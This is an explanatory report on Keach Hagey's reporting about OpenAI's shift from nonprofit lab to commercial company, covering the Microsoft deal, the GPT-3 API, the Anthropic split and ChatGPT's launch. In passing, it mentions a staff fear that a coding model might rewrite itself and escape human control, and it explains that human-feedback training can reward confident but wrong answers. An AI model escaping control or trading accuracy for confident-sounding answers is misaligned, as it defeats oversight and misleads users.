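# Keach Hagey's account of ChatGPT's launch and OpenAI's commercial turn

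## Hagey's reporting and OpenAI before it had a product

OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most intellectual work, and to do it safely and for everyone's benefit. For several years the laboratory published research and had no product to sell. By May 2026 the company was valued at $852 billion and was moving toward a stock-market listing, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

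Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, describes how OpenAI went from a laboratory to a commercial company in *The Optimist: Sam Altman, OpenAI, and the Race to Invent the Future*, a biography published by W. W. Norton in May 2025. Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023, when the board dismissed him and then reinstated him.

### How the account grew

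Hagey reported on media companies before she covered OpenAI. Her first book, *The King of Content* (2018), was about the television and film magnate Sumner Redstone and the fight over his empire. At the Journal, she was on the team that broke the Facebook Files, a prize-winning series, and she investigated Google's advertising business, according to her biography on Keen On America, Andrew Keen's interview podcast.

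In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Hagey and her colleague Berber Jin published a profile in the Journal headlined "The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader". Ian Haworth's review in the Washington Free Beacon, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, traces the book to that article. The Journal ran an excerpt, "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", in March 2025, and the book followed two months later. In May 2025 Hagey also reported in the Journal that OpenAI had dropped its plan to free its business from nonprofit control, and that October she and Jin reported how a promise to stay in California had helped clear the way for the company to go public.

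Hagey drew on more than 250 interviews with Altman's family, teachers, co-founders, colleagues and investors, plus hours with Altman himself, according to the publisher's description on Linden Tree Books' page for *The Optimist*. The interviewing covers Altman's whole life, starting with his childhood in St. Louis, and only part of it bears on OpenAI. The excerpt on his firing draws on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

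Some of these people spoke on the record. Mark Jacobstein, an older colleague at Loopt, the location-sharing startup Altman founded as a student, told Hagey that Altman blurred the line between what he had accomplished and what he might accomplish. Jacobstein added that this habit "in its most toxic form leads to Theranos", the fraudulent blood-testing company. Hagey also reports that senior Loopt employees twice asked the board to remove Altman. A Loopt board member has since denied that those attempts were serious. An outsider can't easily settle the disagreement, because both sides are recalling events from at least fifteen years ago.

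The OpenAI chapters have the same difficulty in a milder form. Hagey's sources described meetings from 2019 or 2022 only after ChatGPT had made the company famous, and often after the 2023 firing had forced them to take a side. She leaves many of them unnamed. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi presumed that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a source for the excerpt, though he said he had no inside knowledge. Murati had also supplied much of the board's material on Altman. If he is right, Hagey and the board relied partly on the same witness, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

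Altman cooperated, but he did not want the book. He called a biography "a decade or two premature", which is a matter of taste. He also objected to "the warping of history" that happens when one person stands in for a company or a whole technology, which he thought unfair to everyone else's work. This warping is a real problem of method, because a biographer will tend to attribute each decision to her subject, including ones that a committee, a rival or a shortage of money would have forced on anybody.

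### Hagey's thesis and its reception

Hagey thinks Altman is best at selling. According to TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, a write-up of a podcast interview, she called him a "fantastic salesman" whose "true superpower is as a fundraiser". The podcast network labels that page "AI-created, human-edited", so the quotes may not be exact, but Keen says she told him much the same thing. Altman describes a future and persuades investors to commit money and researchers to commit years of their careers to it before there is much to see.

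The other half of the thesis is that Altman talks about caution while speeding things up. The headline of the 2023 profile already included the word "contradictions". According to the show's summary of an earlier episode of Keen On America, which is not in Hagey's own words, OpenAI's founders set out to counter the dangers of AI and their charter expressed a wish to avoid a race, but ChatGPT then set one off. The publisher describes Altman more gently, as a dealmaker who "sometimes moves too fast for the people around him".

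Whether this is a contradiction depends on what Altman means by safety. In the interview that TWiT wrote up, Hagey recalled that Altman once defined AI safety as a world that is better with AI than without it. By that definition, a fast release can be safe as long as the good outweighs the harm. Someone who takes safety to mean finishing the tests before the launch will see the same release as a broken promise. Distinguishing the two meanings makes much of the quarrelling inside OpenAI that Hagey describes easier to follow.

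Reviewers mostly accepted Hagey's portrayal of Altman as a salesman. Haworth, in the Washington Free Beacon, counted selling investors a better future among Altman's "ultimate talents". He called the book "impeccably detailed", but complained that it still felt like an extended newspaper profile and agreed with Altman about the timing. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist* instead presented Altman as a "comeback kid" who nearly lost his first company and ended up somewhere better.

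Zvi called the excerpt "by far the most well-researched and complete piece" on the firing, but used Hagey's facts to argue against the popular view of Altman as a master of corporate politics. Zvi thought they showed that Altman made a string of unforced errors and survived because the board handled the conflict worse. Zvi also disliked the excerpt's opening, a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that "the safety people" would destroy OpenAI. Zvi worried that hurried readers would conclude that the board had acted out of fear of AI, when Hagey's evidence pointed to ordinary dishonesty. The worry was fair, since the Keen On America notes attribute the firing to tension between safety advocates and commercial interests, though they also mention the board's belief that it had seen deliberate deception.

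### The nonprofit, the cap and Microsoft

Altman's temperament is only part of Hagey's explanation. The rest is the company's legal form, and that came out of a shortage of money.

OpenAI began as a charity funded by donations. Musk gave $38 million during its first years, and he and Altman both wanted to be chief executive, AP reported. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him, because the founders did not think any one person should control AGI. Musk left in 2018 and stopped funding OpenAI, which Altman said "put the company in a very difficult place".

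The timing was bad because the research was becoming expensive. OpenAI's most promising work was on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets them write and answer questions. These models improved as developers made them larger and trained them on more text, but each enlargement required larger numbers of specialised chips running for longer. When OpenAI announced its new structure in March 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, much of it in computing. The $38 million it had received over several years was a small fraction of that, and a charity has no shares to offer investors who might supply the rest.

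The solution was a capped-profit company underneath the nonprofit. Hagey writes that investors in the company could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders talked about, in which case most of the gain was supposed to belong to the public.

The nonprofit's directors controlled both the nonprofit and the company. Their duty was to the mission, ahead of the company's profits or even its survival, and they could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Hagey told Keen On America that the nonprofit and commercial sides of this "strange structure" were always going to collide. She cited Altman's firing in 2023, when the investors "helplessly sat on the sidelines". She was speaking in May 2025, just after Altman announced that the nonprofit would stay in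 charge but the cap on investors' returns would be removed. She thought the structure was still unstable, with far more money now at stake.

Hagey's structural argument fits a little awkwardly with her biographical one here. If the need for computing was so great, almost any chief executive would have had to find investors and then something to sell. Her answer, as far as she gives one, is that few others could have raised the money. She told Keen that OpenAI's funders would have left with Altman, and that the company needs him to keep raising money as it has. This suggests that his ability to raise money made the commercial turn possible more than it caused it.

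Microsoft was the first big investor, putting in $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI would run its work on Microsoft's cloud computers, and Microsoft became its preferred partner for turning the research into products. Unusually, Microsoft's rights covered only technology short of AGI, so once OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose access to what came next. Hagey said in the TWiT interview that people at the company increasingly admit that AGI is "barely definable", so a very valuable right depended on a term with no settled meaning. She also admitted that she had expected Microsoft to sell OpenAI's technology to businesses and had not foreseen a consumer company.

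The best-documented objection to the deal appears in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was that OpenAI keep the "merge-and-assist" promise in its charter, which said that if another careful project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. Altman agreed. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. This is Amodei's account, and he now runs a competitor, but the text of a contract is easier to check than anyone's tone or motives.

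### Later evidence

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is one of three bodies of evidence that appeared after Hagey's excerpt and can be used to test her account. It came out in the same month as *The Optimist*, and Tim Wu reviewed the two together in The New York Times. Hao had reported from inside OpenAI for a 2020 magazine profile, before the company was famous. Her book covers the company and its industry, while Hagey's focuses on Altman, so it helps address his complaint about history told through a single person. The broader focus does not make the two books fully independent, since insiders who talk to one reporter often talk to another.

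Farrow and Marantz published their New Yorker investigation in April 2026. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the reporting behind the 16,000-word article in a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. The two reporters spoke with Altman more than a dozen times and read the memos that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent to fellow board members in autumn 2023. The memos drew on some seventy pages of internal messages and personnel documents. Documents from the time are a better check on memory than further interviews, although Sutskever and his allies chose these to make a case. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview about the article, Farrow praised both Hagey and Hao but said a "definitive understanding" had still been missing.

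The third is *Musk v. Altman*, which a federal court in Oakland, California, heard over three weeks in April and May 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of unjust enrichment and of breach of charitable trust, in effect taking a charity's assets for private gain. He accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. He also wanted Altman off the board and the company's for-profit status undone. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have control.

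Musk lost on 18 May, when the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed both claims. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they never reached the question of Microsoft's part in it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

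Because the time limit was three years and Musk sued in 2024, the finding implies that he knew, or should have known, what he was complaining of before ChatGPT existed. That fits Hagey's chronology, in which the decisive changes to OpenAI's structure came in 2019, well before the product.

The testimony is more useful than the verdict for checking the rest of Hagey's account. Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to fire Altman. They spoke under oath and faced questions from hostile lawyers, which Hagey's interviewees did not. They also had strong personal interests in their answers. Brockman disclosed during the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats when Altman returned.

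## The GPT-3 API and the split that produced Anthropic, 2020 to 2021

OpenAI released its first commercial product in June 2020, eleven months after Microsoft invested. It was an API that let other companies' software use the language model GPT-3 for a fee, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI that December with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and they founded a competitor, Anthropic.

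### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Training it also took over 100 times as much computing and about 50 times as much text, according to Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, some of them at OpenAI. The newsletter Big Technology reported in 2025 that the project cost tens of millions of dollars and that Amodei had 50 to 60 percent of the company's computing power for it.

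The extra size changed how people could use the model. Earlier systems usually needed further training for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could describe the task in ordinary words, give an example or two and leave a final one unfinished. If the user typed "sea otter" with its French translation and then "cheese" alone, GPT-3 was supposed to infer the task and supply "fromage". It answered 83 percent of common-sense questions about the physical world correctly, more than any other model at the time. But its reading comprehension scores ranged from 36 to 85 percent, and models trained specially for that job generally did better. It could also write fake news articles that readers mostly failed to distinguish from real ones.

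OpenAI's researchers wanted little attention for the GPT-3 paper. They held it back for months and posted it in May 2020 without a company blog post. One employee told Shevlane that releasing "just a really big, dull paper" had seemed responsible, given the staff's worries about AGI.

The API undid that effort. It began around January 2020 as an internal tool to let more staff experiment with the model. Colleagues soon noticed that it might be good enough to sell, and the same employee recalled that the Microsoft agreement gave them "a slight incentive" to make money. By this account, no single executive forced the product on the laboratory. Brockman promoted it to the press, telling Fortune (2020) that customers would need "no machine learning expertise". Web searches for GPT-3 peaked in late July, nearly two months after the paper appeared, when early users were posting examples online,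 including working code.

### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it. The revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Models this large were too expensive for most small businesses to run themselves. And OpenAI could respond to misuse, which it could not do once anyone could download the model.

The third reason is that a model offered through an API runs on the seller's computers, so the seller can monitor requests, set rules and cut off customers who break them. OpenAI started with a private beta limited to approved users. It reviewed each application before it went live, considering how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it. The company said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

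Offering GPT-3 through an API let OpenAI both refuse harmful customers and charge the rest. Shevlane points out that this control works only while nobody offers an equivalent model without it. OpenAI had released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, and outsiders published their own copies within four to seven months. About two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, there was still no open copy, mostly because few groups could assemble the necessary computing power and engineers.

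The decision served both caution and profit, so it can't show by itself which one OpenAI cared about more. Shevlane allows that protection against misuse may have been a bonus on top of a business strategy. But one of his OpenAI interviewees saw the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2", which suggests that at least some staff had safety in mind from the start.

Others at OpenAI objected to the launch. According to SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, the safety team worried that a model good at writing code might rewrite its own code and escape human control. The company launched anyway and largely overruled the team's later requests for tighter limits. The guide is second-hand and not very careful, since it calls Amodei the head of safety when he was vice president of research. But it does attribute the resistance to the people closest to him.

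### What early customers did with it

GPT-3 never rewrote itself, but seedier trouble did arise. One early customer was Latitude, a Utah startup whose game AI Dungeon continued a fantasy story from whatever the player typed. Simonite (2021), in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, reported that OpenAI had given Latitude early access and used the game in its marketing as an example of what the technology could do. Yet OpenAI's guidance from September 2020 described open-ended applications of this kind, in which users can generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as especially easy to misuse.

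OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is a staff review of the first two years. The staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had limited the length of GPT-3's output to guard against it. The hundreds of people they caught trying to misuse the model had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. When the staff tested longer outputs, they found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke the rules.

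They also admitted that they had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than they might have, because they first thought of the model as an internal research artifact. A company has little reason to invent such an admission, so it is more persuasive than the review's general conclusion that the approach had worked.

Customers also overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions. OpenAI's researchers had begun that work as long-term safety research, and they learned through the API that it also had commercial value.

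### The quarrel among the leaders

Hagey's fullest account of why the Amodeis left is a March 2026 Journal article she wrote with Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. The reporters interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, but did not name their sources.

Hagey traces the split to 2016, at a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, then at Google, lived there with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy and later joined OpenAI's board. Brockman often visited. One day he argued that the makers of AI had to tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei and Karnofsky thought it wiser to tell the government first. Brockman later came to believe that this conversation captured the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei joined OpenAI that year and considered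 quitting in 2017, when Brockman proposed raising money by selling AGI to governments, including Russia's and China's.

Altman took over the leadership in 2018, after Musk left. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Amodei then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. The two promises were compatible only if "in charge" was read very literally. The pact with Brockman and Sutskever is better corroborated than almost anything else in the feud. Farrow and Marantz also report it, in a passage that Zvi quotes, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed to them that it existed, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed their description of it.

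The next fight was over the language models, which later became OpenAI's business. Alec Radford, a researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, the research director, wanted to keep him out. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. At a staff meeting, Dario listed the reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified. Altman and Brockman gave in, and Brockman stayed off the project.

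Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. He resented Brockman discussing the company's charter on a podcast, because Amodei had contributed more to the charter than Brockman had. When Brockman asked him to check a slide, Amodei was angry to discover that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama without him. In 2019 he asked to become vice president of research. That November, Altman told the board by email that Amodei would report directly to him and get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

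The peace lasted a few months. Altman then called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of getting colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, saying another executive had told him so. Daniela brought in that executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about, and Altman denied having said it. In March 2020 he asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power and creating bureaucracy to get her way. Altman, who had read it beforehand, called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the fight grew so bad that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

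Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two kinds. Market companies, OpenAI among them, expected to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. Public-good companies would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He accepted selling products but objected to the proportion, because he thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

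### Power, credit and safety

Hagey and Jin accept that the group left over safety, but they also cite "personal wounds that have never healed" and a struggle over power and credit. The November email is their best evidence, because it was written at the time and a chief executive doesn't usually guarantee someone equal publicity in writing unless that person has complained. Amodei's two conditions for staying also support their account, since both were about whom he would work with and answer to.

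Amodei attributed the departure to the character of OpenAI's leaders. "The leaders of a company, they have to be trustworthy people," he told Big Technology, and said that working for someone dishonest means "contributing to something bad". He also said that he ran the training of the models, but other people decided when to release them, how to deploy them and how the company presented itself.

Those limits make Hagey's distinction hard to apply. If Amodei feared a careless release, then having no say over releases was a safety problem, and he needed more power to fix it. Some of his colleagues believed instead that he was using safety to gain control of the company. He would have asked to report to the board with either motive.

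The people who left with Amodei are better evidence, because a slight over a meeting with Obama might explain one resignation but not easily a dozen. Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, told Big Technology that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people of its views. Friendship may account for some of the departures, since the circle around Amodei was close enough to be nicknamed "the pandas", but the memo and Clark's recollection both describe a dispute about what OpenAI was for.

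Hao gives that dispute more weight. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of *Empire of AI*, she calls the departure "The Divorce" and traces it to a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. She writes that because Amodei took it very seriously, he saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity, where others might have seen ordinary executive behaviour.

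The biggest difference between the two accounts is that Hagey and Jin's article mentions neither the Microsoft deal nor the API. This is a difference of emphasis, since the article doesn't rule out a quarrel over either. Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao's book corroborates almost everything in Hagey's. The dates also favour combining the two accounts, because Amodei took a promotion in autumn 2019 and stayed for another year even after discovering Microsoft's veto over mergers. The veto probably damaged his trust in Altman without being enough to make him leave.

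The role of release speed in the split is harder to assess. Hao describes Amodei as wanting to accelerate AI development while holding back adoption. Inside OpenAI, Amodei had argued for making the language models bigger as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, and the API conflicted with the second part of that plan. Shevlane found that onlookers often cited the API as the reason for the departures, but they were guessing, because the people who left had not criticised OpenAI in public. Amodei had spoken warmly of GPT-3 to The New York Times. By 2025 Anthropic was earning most of its revenue through its own API, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that OpenAI's choices on partnerships and releases had become standard "including at Anthropic". If the API was a grievance in 2020, the objection was probably to its timing and to who made the decision.

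Some people who worried about AI safety thought Amodei's half of the plan was the dangerous one. Connor Leahy, a researcher who studied such models, told Shevlane that most of the field had considered scaling silly before GPT-3, and that this had slowed progress. He said OpenAI "just torched all of that".

The accounts conflict on a few points. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had accused the Amodei siblings only of "political behavior", but according to Amodei's notes, which Zvi quotes from their article, he alleged a coup. The accounts also differ on who the main opponent was. In Hagey and Jin's account, most of the fights are with Brockman, and Altman makes things worse by promising something to each side. Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Hagey and Jin's version better explains the fight over the language project, while the notes fit what Amodei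 has since said about untrustworthy leaders. He now has a commercial reason to say it, since Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic's internal strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

### Two companies

Anthropic began on Zoom during the pandemic. Its 15 to 20 employees later met for weekly lunches in a San Francisco park, bringing their own chairs. They planned to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that competitors would feel pressure to match, and publish their findings, except for the core technical details. Amodei told investors that Anthropic could build such models at a tenth of the usual cost. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was among the first to invest. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later collapsed in fraud, reportedly invested $500 million in nonvoting shares.

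After the departure, OpenAI still employed people who worried about catastrophe. Funding for AI safety research exceeded $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, and people on online forums encouraged believers to take jobs at the laboratories they trusted least. New recruits refilled OpenAI's safety teams while others went to Anthropic, according to *Gods and Demons*. Many of these people came to put the worst interpretation on Altman's actions. They believed he was turning safety work into products, since scaling laws, code generation and training models on human feedback had all started as safety projects.

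## The release of ChatGPT and the rush to sell it, 2022 to early 2023

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to anyone who opened an account. It ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of the model OpenAI had sold through its API since 2020. OpenAI also had a much stronger model, GPT-4, but was still preparing it for release. By mid-March 2023 the company was selling a $20 subscription and access to GPT-4, and Microsoft had agreed to invest billions more.

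### Why the older model went first

OpenAI was already showing GPT-4 to a few people in the summer of 2022. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath's survey of the unsealed evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, quotes Toner recalling that the board saw a demonstration that summer. On 24 August Altman gave another over dinner at Bill Gates's house on Lake Washington, according to the draft of an unpublished book by Nadella that became an exhibit in the case. The draft calls what he showed "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4". The book was in development in 2023, so the name may have been added in hindsight, but the plan fits what Hagey and others have described since.

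Hagey and Hao were among the sources for The Last Invention's *Speedrun* (2025), a podcast episode in which the reporter Andy Mills recounts the launch. In this account, OpenAI had already decided to offer the public a chatbot but wanted to wait for GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 was buggy and still made things up. Then a rumour spread through the company that Anthropic also had a chatbot and might release it first. OpenAI's executives believed that the first company to make a name with such a product would take most of the market, and they didn't want to look like copycats. They decided to release their existing chat interface with GPT-3.5, without a press release or advertising. Public use hardly mattered to them as long as the technology industry knew OpenAI had been first.

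Mills names Hagey and Hao as sources only for the point that OpenAI's staff expected little interest outside Silicon Valley. He introduces the rumour of a race with Anthropic with "allegedly" and gives no source for it, so it would be wrong to call it Hagey's finding, though it is consistent with her view of Altman.

The Atlantic has also reported that Altman wanted to beat a competitor. Some employees worried that OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product, but Altman "forged ahead", according to a 2025 article quoted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. He also wanted to see how ordinary people would use the technology. This corroboration is weaker than it looks, because Hao had co-written The Atlantic's earlier reporting on the launch. The rumour was half right, as Anthropic had built a chatbot, Claude, but did not release it until March 2023.

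Messages from the time are better evidence that rivals affected OpenAI's release plans, though they concern a different rival. In 2022, OpenAI's leaders were worried about Stability AI, a startup that let anyone download its models for free. In texts that Heath reproduces, Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open models as "a side show" and not going far enough to "really hurt stability". Murati wanted to reach more developers, but she objected to releasing something within a couple of weeks "at any cost" just because Stability was about to release a similar model. At least two of OpenAI's leaders were therefore arguing, before or around the launch of ChatGPT, about how much a competitor should influence release dates.

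### How OpenAI taught the model to converse

After its main training, a language model continues whatever text a user gives it. If the user types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI had to train GPT-3.5 further before it would behave like a conversation partner.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) describes a training method close to the one behind InstructGPT, the instruction-following models that API customers had preferred. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. The trainers then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, it had the chatbot produce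 answers, scored them with the reward model and adjusted the chatbot in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The ratings improved the chatbot's conversational style more than its knowledge. A trainer can prefer a clear, confident answer without noticing that it is wrong, and the reward model then learns to score such answers highly. Liam Fedus, who later led this kind of training at OpenAI, recalled that the first version "couldn't even do arithmetic", according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024).

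The chat window mattered more to most users than any improvement in the model's ability. API customers had needed to write code, or at least know how to phrase a prompt. With ChatGPT, users could ask for something and ask again if they disliked the result. Fortune reported that within weeks a software executive was using it to debug his code.

### A "research preview"

A few weeks before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's executive team spent an entire meeting debating whether to release it, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told CNBC. "People were not 100% sure" that it was right or worth their time, he said in remarks quoted by OODA Loop. OpenAI had a limited number of the specialised chips that run these models, and it saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman was the one who argued for "just trying it".

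OpenAI came close to shelving the chatbot in autumn 2022. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes in early 2023, in an interview that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

These recollections fit the story about Anthropic but make it a less complete explanation. If Altman already wanted to try the chatbot and his colleagues were lukewarm, the rumour may have settled an existing argument. Lightcap and Brockman are also describing their own company's famous success, and a story about modest people surprised by their invention is more flattering than one about a race.

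OpenAI's staff called ChatGPT a "research preview" partly out of modesty. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the company wanted public feedback to help fix its flaws. Fedus said they "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance", since the underlying technology was about two years old. Altman likewise announced it as "an early demo" with many limitations, though he also predicted that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal". The label was also useful because people forgive mistakes in a preview that they would complain about in a product.

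The launch was so quiet that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Some who did know started a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman soon announced that it had reached one million users in five days. These details come from The Atlantic's November 2023 reporting, quoted in Willison (2023). According to The Last Invention, the bet covered the first weekend, and OpenAI had provided enough server capacity for 100,000 people. Employees later put "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers.

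The bets are hard to reconcile with Hagey's picture of Altman as a salesman, because he hardly promoted ChatGPT. He wrote a few posts in lower case and pointed out its limitations, and the public adopted it with little other encouragement from him.

### What the board knew

Hagey's excerpt includes ChatGPT's launch among the things Altman kept from the nonprofit board. According to Zvi's summary of the excerpt, Altman did not tell the directors about ChatGPT in advance "at all".

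Toner had already made the claim in public in May 2024, when she told The TED AI Show, a podcast, that nobody had informed the board beforehand and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". She gave this as an example of a wider complaint, quoted in Fortune (2024), that Altman had for years obstructed the board by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying outright.

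Toner repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition that jurors in *Musk v. Altman* watched on 6 May 2026. According to Robertson and Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, she said that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised that nobody had told her, because she was used to the board not being very well informed. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that she presented the launch as part of a pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

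McCauley backed her up in a separate deposition, which Heath quotes. A lawyer asked whether Altman's failure to inform the board before ChatGPT's release was one of the incidents that led to his firing, and she answered "Yes." The lawyer asked the same about five other incidents, including the disputed safety reviews of GPT-4 features and a test in India. McCauley was agreeing to the lawyer's wording, and her answer doesn't show how much weight she gave to ChatGPT compared with the others.

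"The board" is a loose term here, because three of its nine members at the time, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were executives who knew about the launch. Toner and McCauley describe a failure to tell the outside directors, whose job was to supervise those executives. The complaint still stands, but Brockman and Sutskever share a little of the responsibility, because either of them could have sent an email too. Hagey blames Altman, who as chief executive had the clearest duty to tell them.

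Altman's defenders can reasonably reply that ChatGPT was a small preview of known technology, and that a board doesn't expect notice of every new feature. The directors had already seen the far more capable GPT-4. Some of OpenAI's own safety staff also missed the launch, so the outside directors weren't singled out. As far as the betting pool shows, nobody at the company guessed even a tenth of the demand that arrived within a week. Toner and McCauley were describing the launch after it had become the most important thing OpenAI ever did, when it was hard to remember how unimportant it had once seemed.

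Lightcap's recollection counts against this reply. He pointed out that Altman usually moves quickly from topic to topic, so an entire meeting on one topic "meant it was important". If the executives thought the launch deserved that much of their time, they should have written a paragraph about it to the people supervising them. OpenAI was also changing its policy, even if the model was old. It had previously screened applications from businesses one at a time, and was now about to offer a conversational model directly to the public.

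An email from Altman to the board makes the reply even harder to accept. On 1 October 2022, two months before the launch, he told the directors that OpenAI wanted to release a language model "with the approximate capability of GPT-3" that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from publishing equally powerful models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. He added that the board would discuss the strategy further at its next meeting. The email came out in the litigation, and Willison (2026) published the passage.

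In October, then, Altman did consider a planned release worth the board's attention, although the model was no better than one OpenAI had been selling for two years. He was also candid about the competitive motive. OpenAI could switch ChatGPT off if it went badly, but it could not withdraw a model that people had downloaded, so a director could sensibly want notice of the October release without insisting on it for ChatGPT. Still, the email shows that Altman had discussed at least one release of older technology with his board.

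It also complicates Toner's picture of a board that learned everything from Twitter, because on at least this occasion the directors heard about a plan early enough to object. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time and released no open language model of this kind until 2025.

Altman's reported answers under oath were more general, and those quoted here do not deal with ChatGPT. In May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he misled people in business. Altman first replied that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo pressed him, he said "I do not think so", according to DW. Molo also suggested that people Altman had done business with called him deceptive and a liar. Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

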